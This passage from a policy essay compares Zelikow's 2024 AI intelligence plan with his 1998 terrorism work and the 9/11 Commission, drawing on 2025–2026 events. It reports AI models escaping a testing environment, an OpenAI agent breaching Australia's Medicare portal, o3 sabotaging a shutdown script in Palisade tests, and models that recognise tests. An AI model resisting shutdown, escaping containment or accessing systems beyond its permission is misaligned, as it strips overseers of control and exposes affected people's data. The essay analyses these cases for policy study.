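Zelikow explained the plan's reasoning in an interview with the Hoover Institution in early 2025. When the interviewer asked about threats from authoritarian governments, he replied, "As for the great dangers, we don't know." He said that predictions about revolutionary technologies are usually wrong and that nobody knew what AI would be like in even a year or two. Leading scientists disagreed about whether AI might escape human control. His group's answer was that "we don't know who's right", so government should be able to evaluate the danger and get ready if it proved serious.

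The case for evaluation is that a government acting on a guess may ban something harmless or ignore something deadly. Even someone who thinks disaster unlikely should be willing to pay for a test that can tell the two apart in time. This partly answers Flora Lewis's objection about unknown odds, since the AI plan begins with the threat, which the 1998 study group had set aside. But evaluation reveals much more about what someone could do with a model than about how likely anyone is to try, and a government needs to know both to set a budget.

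The approach also suits some dangers better than others. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack. Establishing that a model will stay under control in untested situations is much harder, particularly if the model can recognize a test. Even if Zelikow's group built an excellent evaluation service, it might still not know which scientists were right about loss of control.

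Zelikow thought a ban on research would probably be futile. He compared AI with nuclear fission, where the government did not ban research but had to work at the frontier itself. The comparison omits how tightly the government then controlled the field. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a monopoly on fissile material and made information about atomic weapons secret by default. The written plan leaves more room for restrictions than the interview did. In the plan, he and his colleagues accepted that better-informed governments might limit who could create more advanced AI, and they wanted a playbook ready for when AI systems began to improve themselves. Learning about the dangers first therefore postpones the decision on a ban, and the delay could be harmful if a danger develops within months.

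### What carried over from 1998 and 2004

Neither the plan nor the interview mentions September 11 or the 1998 essay. Zelikow's biography in the plan says he directed "three successful bipartisan national commissions" but does not name them. He does not seem to have made the comparison with AI elsewhere in public by late 2026. The description of his August 2024 video, the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says that Russia, North Korea and Iran might turn AI into a weapon but does not mention 9/11. The description of a podcast interview from that July, War on the Rocks' *Mitigating Risks in a Volatile World*, covers his work on the Commission but not AI. He was also not among the three witnesses whom the House Intelligence Committee (2026) called for its May hearing on the lessons of 9/11.

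Others have used similar language. In Morgan's *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (2026), the Stanford intelligence scholar Amy Zegart warns that the shift of expertise to private companies could expose America to a technological "Pearl Harbor". The similarities below don't show that Zelikow consciously reused his earlier work.

| | Carter and colleagues, 1998 | 9/11 Commission, 2004 | Zelikow and colleagues, 2024 |
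|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to close | Foreign and domestic agencies; crime and war | Foreign and domestic intelligence | Companies know the models; governments know the enemies |
| Lead body for warning | National Terrorism Intelligence Center, inside the FBI | National Counterterrorism Center | One or more evaluation bodies, starting with the AI safety institutes |
| Work with business | Nonprofit institute for network security | Voluntary preparedness standard | Partnership with frontier AI companies |
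| Allies | Full exchange of information | More exchange with trusted allies | Joint evaluation and countermeasures by a small coalition |
| Warning signs | Intelligence on groups that might have the motive and means | Analysts imagine the attack and list its signs | Evaluators build the feared capability to learn its signs |

The 2024 plan most resembles the earlier work in addressing the gap between institutions that are each doing their own job. An AI company could do everything reasonable to make its product safe and still have no idea what a hostile state was training. An intelligence agency might learn of the project but lack the engineers to understand it. The evaluation body would work inside and outside the companies to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

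The history of the counterterrorism center suggests that creating such a body is not enough. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), analysts at the center and the CIA already had access to information about the man who tried to bomb the Detroit flight in 2009, but nobody connected it. The committee still considers the center effective. An AI institute would fail in the same way if it had both the test results and the intelligence but did not connect them.

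A less obvious similarity is the preference for legal and financial pressure over regulation. The 1998 essay relied on insurance ratings. The 9/11 Commission wanted its preparedness standard to define the care that a company legally owed its employees and the public, and the AI plan offers safe harbors. Zelikow's legal background may help explain this, although other members of all three groups also knew the law well.

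### What is missing or reversed

The 2024 AI plan drops the 1998 essay's endorsement of preemptive force. It does not propose strikes on an enemy's laboratories or data centers, and it discusses attacks on data centers only in terms of how to defend the allies' own.

By 2024 Zelikow also saw less promise in treaties. He and his colleagues judged that universal controls had a bad record, and they considered the biological and chemical weapons conventions discouraging precedents. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 1998 essay backed a biological weapons treaty that relied on ordinary criminal courts rather than international inspectors. Still, a prosecution treaty works only if almost every country joins, while the AI plan starts with two countries.

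The balance of power between government and industry has reversed. The 1998 plan relied on the Pentagon's buying power, but AI companies have far more private money than governments are likely to offer them. Zelikow told Hoover that this was the critical difference from nuclear energy, where governments had the capabilities and the people. He cited the oil, telecommunications and aerospace industries as precedents for the partnership. But aerospace depended mainly on government contracts for about its first generation, which gave Washington more influence over aerospace companies than it has over AI companies.

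Planning for the aftermath was a large part of the 1998 proposals, but the AI plan covers preparedness in only two short paragraphs. This is surprising because Zelikow had recently directed the Covid Crisis Group, whose 2023 book, *Lessons from the Covid War*, blamed America's poor response less on a lack of science than on governments that had no practical plans and little ability to carry them out. The AI plan cites COVID mainly as evidence that the country is still poorly prepared for biological dangers. When the Hoover interviewer asked about the COVID inquiry, Zelikow called the world's biodefenses "already obviously pretty tattered" and talked about AI's ability to design new molecules. If the COVID group was right, an accurate warning about an AI-designed pathogen would do little good until health agencies could act on it.

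### Building dangerous models to counter them

The plan's most contested proposal is for governments to build dangerous models themselves. In much of the evaluation, testers would try to draw harmful abilities out of existing models, but Zelikow and colleagues expected a major part of the work to involve models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". They called this a "morally challenging necessity" because such models might be the best way to develop countermeasures. Evaluators might also learn from them which signs intelligence agencies should look for to detect someone else building one.

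The argument about signs extends the Commission's warning method. Analysts could have worked out the warning signs of a suicide hijacking just by thinking it through, but nobody can be sure what a secret program to train a harmful model looks like from outside. Building such a model might show how much computing power, or what unusual data and specialists, the work requires. However, the authors give no examples, and some of the most important steps may leave no trace outside the data center.

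The 2024 plan bases its approach to countermeasures on an analogy with biology. Zelikow overstated the analogy in the interview when he said that scientists "have to develop the virus in order to develop a vaccine for it". The plan says more carefully that vaccine designers work with dangerous pathogens and sometimes develop them. Usually the pathogen already exists, and Moderna designed its COVID vaccine from the published genetic sequence. Creating a new and more dangerous virus to get ahead of nature or an enemy is much more disputed. The analogy works better for computer security, because a model that finds a flaw in widely used software gives defenders the chance to repair it, while a model that designs a new toxin does not thereby supply an antidote.

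Biology also shows how defensive work can go wrong. The Justice Department concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines, though a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. A harmful AI model would be easier to steal than a pathogen in one respect, because a thief could copy it and leave the original in place. The plan's warning that nobody can recall an open-weight model would also apply to a stolen copy of a harmful model built for defensive work.

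A model might also escape without being stolen. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment, as the host Sebastian Mallaby recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute.* The incident makes containment a practical problem for government evaluators, who would be working with models trained to do harm, though it does not prove that they would lose control of them.

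Zelikow and colleagues compared the necessary safeguards to those of the laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens, and said government would have to regulate the evaluation work itself. They cited RAND researchers who grade the protection of AI systems in five levels. The highest is meant to hold off the most capable states, and the researchers thought it probably necessary but out of reach without substantial government help. Zelikow and colleagues believed that only a few governments could take the precautions needed for the most sensitive data centers. These measures deal mainly with theft and outside attack. In their discussion of arms control, they also admitted that attempts to improve oversight of highly risky research had been disappointing "even in the United States", which weakens the case for modeling an AI program on biology.

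The plan is vague about who would oversee the evaluators and names no overseers comparable to those of the 1998 intelligence center, though it does favor keeping civilian institutes in the lead. In *Locked Down*, a 2026 commentary, Leicht accepts that AI raises real security risks but fears that governments will use those risks to concentrate power. He would divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. This division would fit the plan with little change, but sharing the work more widely would also create more opportunities for leaks.

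The plan also doesn't specify how dangerous a model may become before evaluators must stop. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that societies should decide how much harm from AI is acceptable through democratic deliberation. Zelikow and colleagues want elected governments to weigh the risks of commercial products, but a secret model built to do harm would be hard to debate publicly in the same way.

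The case for pushing existing models to their limits is much stronger than the case for purpose-built ones, because existing models are already in use and an enemy can push them too. Governments could develop purpose-built models only when intelligence shows that an adversary is building one, but Zelikow and colleagues want to build them partly to learn what such intelligence would look like.

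## How well the terrorism comparison fits AI, judged by events since 2024

Zelikow and colleagues expected an intelligence and defense program for AI to take shape in 2025. Over the next two years, governments and companies took several steps that resemble their plan. These steps give some idea of which parts of the plan were practical, but they don't show that anyone was following it, since many people were proposing similar things.

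### What became of the proposals

In 2025 both institutes at the center of the plan got new names and remits closer to what Zelikow wanted. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test for demonstrable risks to national security and assess rival countries' AI systems. Zelikow had told the Hoover Institution that he understood the Trump administration's wish to trim regulation, but that it needed to keep some of the American institute's skills.

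The American center survived on a small scale. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives its budget as $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a leading AI company earns. Zelikow and colleagues had called for "a massive public effort". A center of that size can test a Chinese model that anyone can download, but it can hardly reproduce what a hostile government might be training in secret. The national laboratories may be doing such work in classified programs, so the center's public budget doesn't show how much the government is doing overall.

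In September 2026, the White House strained the partnership between the two countries by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share anything. The institute regained access after 17 days, when the administration reversed the request.

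Zelikow and colleagues anticipated this kind of trouble, warning that the habits and laws of national security work were "bound to obstruct multinational coalition work". They noted that the American-British nuclear partnership of the 1940s had broken down before the two governments repaired it. But they proposed nothing that would have given Britain a right of access. Two days after news of the reversal, Britain and Canada announced that they would share information on frontier AI risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The agreement widens the coalition, but Canada cannot give Britain early access to American models.

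Testing before release also remained voluntary in the United States. According to Ferguson, President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, asking some companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release. The 2024 plan began with voluntary measures too, but it relied on the courts to give them force.

The companies went further than governments in giving outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. Zelikow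 and colleagues had named METR and Apollo as groups that could help governments with testing.

These arrangements partly answer the complaint that companies evaluate their own models. Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall's four ingredients of effective self-regulation in America: independent expert assessment, a disadvantage for companies that stay out, broad participation, and an outside authority that gives the judgments weight. Embedded evaluators provide the first, but the companies chose to admit them, and no regulator has to act on what they find. The evaluators also lack the classified intelligence that the 2024 plan proposed combining with technical knowledge, so they can judge a company's model better than they can predict what an enemy might build.

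The presumption against releasing open-weight models has fared worst. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record covered the findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Zelikow's group had worried mostly about American models helping America's rivals, and less about American businesses coming to depend on Chinese models. The chairs wanted to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and build up American open models. Their proposal fits the 2024 plan only if someone independent tests the American models before release.

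The British AI Security Institute has measured how long such restrictions might delay the spread of dangerous abilities. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If other dangerous abilities spread as fast, governments have perhaps half a year between when an ability first appears and when it becomes generally available. This makes early evaluation more useful, but only to a government that can produce countermeasures in that time.

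### The House review and the missing measures

On August 31, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee published its bipartisan review of the 9/11 Commission's work, which compared the challenge of AI to the one the government faced before 9/11. Zelikow has not made this comparison in public. The review quoted Benjamin Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor, who had testified that AI presented "a similar kind of challenge" to the one the Commission called a failure of imagination. Buchanan said that the government before 2001 could not take seriously a threat that didn't fit its categories, or connect information scattered across institutions. With AI, he said, the technology is advancing faster than institutions can adapt, and private companies hold the most important information.

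The Committee devoted one of its twenty recommendations to "Black Swan" risks from AI. It worried mainly that advanced models could make it much easier for terrorists to build biological or other weapons, and it admitted that companies could not fully control such uses. It saw no single solution, but recommended that the intelligence agencies and "policymakers more broadly" consider carefully how to prevent misuse. It also wanted the agencies to adopt AI faster, with testing, human oversight and protections for civil liberties. Elsewhere the Committee asked the agencies to exchange more threat information with private companies, and asked Congress to put more money into new technology.

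Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* mocked the report, estimating that about a tenth of the text concerned AI and asking what specific measure the country should take. The complaint is a little unfair, since better exchange with companies would be a specific measure if somebody carried it out. But the AI recommendation assigns no one to test models, lists no warning signs and sets no deadline. George Tenet's 1998 declaration of war on al Qaeda failed partly because each agency thought it was meant for another, and agencies could easily read "policymakers more broadly" the same way.

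The omission is odd because the Committee knew of the remedy. Its chapter on current vulnerabilities quoted the 9/11 Commission on making imagination routine and mentioned indicators and warnings, but the Committee didn't apply the method to AI. "Black swan" is a poor name for a danger that specialists had been discussing for years, because the term usually means an event that almost nobody foresaw. The recommendation also leaves out loss of control, although evidence of AI agents acting outside their instructions was accumulating at the time.

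### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

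As with the CIA's failure to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa, important information did not reach the people who needed it, but the remedy adopted in 2004, the National Counterterrorism Center, would not have helped much. The center draws on government records, and in this case a foreign company held the useful ones. The CIA also had no commercial reason to withhold information from the FBI, whereas a company that reports a breach risks lawsuits and losing customers.

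The 2024 plan's reliance on lawsuits could make that problem worse, because a company that fears ruin has a reason to say as little as possible. Governments could weaken that incentive by giving the plan's safe harbor only to companies that report incidents promptly. Zelikow and colleagues tied the protection to following good practice but did not set a deadline for reporting.

American policy has since moved toward compulsory reporting. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But requiring developers to tell the US government does not ensure that Australia is warned. Australia is also one of the Five Eyes countries that the 2024 plan would not automatically admit to its inner group. Incident reports would need to go to any country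 whose systems were affected, whether or not it was trusted with the most secret research.

A reporting rule also can't help until a company knows what its agent has done. Some of the delay may have occurred because the company hadn't noticed, and if so, better monitoring would have mattered more than better sharing. The case supports the general lesson about sharing information, but the main gap was between companies and governments, as Buchanan and Zelikow had both described, rather than between agencies.

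### Is the danger worth the money?

Flora Lewis's objection about unknown odds applies to AI as well, and people who want money for defense have an incentive to make the odds sound high. Break-even analysis asks instead how likely a disaster would have to be for a program to pay for itself:

**break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)**

Suppose a program costs $1 billion a year and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected annual saving is $100 billion multiplied by the annual probability of the disaster without the program, so the program breaks even at a probability of 1 percent a year. Someone who thinks the probability is higher should support the program, and someone who thinks it is much lower should want a cheaper or more effective one.

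The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this reasoning to American homeland security in their 2011 book *Terror, Security, and Money*. They estimated that annual spending had risen by about $75 billion since September 11, and generously assumed that the increase removed 45 percent of the risk. To be justified, the added spending would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, or more than four a day, each causing $100 million of damage. Nothing in the American record comes near that, which is strong evidence that the country spent too much on countering ordinary terrorism.

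The result is less decisive for the kind of terrorism that worried Zelikow in 1998. With a loss of $200 billion, roughly the scale of some estimates for September 11, the same formula requires five attacks every six years. With a loss of $5 trillion, which a nuclear explosion in a large city might cause, it requires about one every thirty years. Much of the new spending had little to do with nuclear weapons, so it may still not have been worth the money, but the answer depends heavily on the size of the disaster assumed.

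This is also the formula's weakness when applied to AI. If the loss in the illustration is $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even probability falls to one in ten thousand a year, and almost any program looks worthwhile. The result depends just as much on the share of risk the program removes, which officials know very little about. If the $1 billion program removes only a thousandth of the risk of the $1 trillion disaster, it breaks even only if the disaster is certain to happen every year. Zelikow and colleagues didn't give a price for their program or estimate how much danger it would remove. A massive program needs more evidence than the American center's $10 million budget, which is easy to defend on these terms.

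AI threats may be easier to measure than terrorism was in 1998, at least in cybersecurity. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. In April 2026, it announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Both accounts came from Anthropic, which benefits when people think its products are powerful, and Ferguson reads its restricted release of Mythos partly as a threat to rival companies. Independent testing is a good way to address that suspicion. But counting successful intrusions does little to help estimate the odds of a disaster that kills thousands.

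### A danger that may have no enemy

The Commission's warning method depends on working out what an enemy needs for an attack, but loss of control over AI may involve no one who wants to do harm. In that case, there would be no one to arrest or stop at a border and no government to deter, and the first signs would probably appear in a company's own test results and activity logs.

Some of those signs already exist. In May 2025 Palisade Research tested whether OpenAI's o3 model would let itself be shut down. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 with one. The large effect of one instruction suggests that the model was often continuing its task rather than protecting itself. Dodge, a researcher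 at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, therefore go too far when they take such results to mean that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". Still, the seven cases of sabotage despite the instruction would be troubling in a system that controlled anything important.

Much of Zelikow's approach still works without an enemy. The four steps of warning can start from a question about how a system might fail, as the risk analysis proposed in 1998 would have done. The Commission's point about strong cockpit doors also applies to AI agents. An agent without permission to enter a medical database is safer whether a criminal has hijacked it or it has misunderstood its instructions.

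The judgment about whom to trust doesn't carry over as well. Keeping the most sensitive findings among a few allies makes sense against a hostile state. But if the danger is an AI system that nobody controls, Americans are also safer when a Chinese laboratory learns how to prevent the failure. Zelikow accepted part of this in the Hoover interview, where he said the United States could talk to the Chinese about general AI safety because they shared many concerns. But he would keep them out of the group studying the most dangerous capabilities, and that group might be where researchers learned the most about loss of control. Governments would have to separate findings that help prevent accidents from those that help build weapons, which would be difficult because sometimes the same finding would do both.

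### Security against standards and treaties

Treating AI as a security problem may also push out more ordinary ways of protecting the public. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons often use talk of an arms race and existential risk to discard the strict safety thresholds of the nuclear age. It criticizes, among other work, a 2025 publication that Eric Schmidt, one of Zelikow's co-authors, wrote with Dan Hendrycks.

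Events in Washington lend this some support. Ferguson recounts that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI and tied its policy to "global AI dominance". The September request about British testing shows another drawback, because officials justified it on security grounds and it gave independent evaluators less access. Zelikow and colleagues can reply that their plan asked the institutes to publish analyses and guidance that would grow into formal standards. They might add that a security mission gave an administration hostile to regulation a reason to keep its testing center. That is plausible, but nobody can know whether the center would have survived otherwise, and a government can easily carry out the secret part of such a plan and neglect the public part.

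The dispute over arms control is sharper. Ferguson, Zelikow's colleague at Hoover, thinks the United States and China should agree to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, much as the nuclear powers agreed on nonproliferation in the 1960s. He fears that China, seeing that it is falling behind, might act before America can use its advantage, perhaps by asserting control over the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip factories. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but Ferguson argues that China has reason to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable. He also wants AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

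In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues were doubtful about such an agreement but did not rule it out. They noted that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and did so only after their worst confrontation had passed. Successful agreements also required each side to understand what the other needed and to have some practical way to check compliance. With AI, companies held the capabilities, and governments had not yet seriously evaluated the threat. This argument is mainly about timing, and it has weakened as governments have learned more about frontier models.

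Dodge and Hochberg reject the idea altogether. They start from the same fact as Ferguson, China's disadvantage, and draw the opposite conclusion: China wants a treaty because it would slow America down while Beijing cheated. American courts and companies would obey the rules and the Chinese Communist Party would not. They compare this with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of later agreements. They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any visible change. They would deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent instead. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their paper containing the verification argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

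Their history is selective. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors verify it. But inspectors could count missiles, and Ferguson doesn't explain how they would count models or find a copy on a hidden server. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, which leaves very little time to negotiate his proposed ban on models of that level. A treaty would therefore have to cover later and more capable systems, or the large concentrations of chips needed to train them.

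The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer are also hard to enforce. They report that prosecutors in Singapore charged three men over the alleged diversion of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If the controls are this easy to get around, the risk of cheating is not a reason to prefer them to a treaty. They do have the advantage that America and its allies can tighten them without Chinese consent, but they do nothing to reassure Beijing. If Ferguson is right about Chinese fears, stricter controls could make the crisis over Taiwan more likely.

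Work on verification would help decide between these positions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest it as a future task for the British institute, which they think could act as an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. A reliable way to monitor large training runs would greatly strengthen the case for negotiation. It would also help Zelikow's evaluators detect secret programs, although China would have to let monitors in or leave some trace that outsiders could see.
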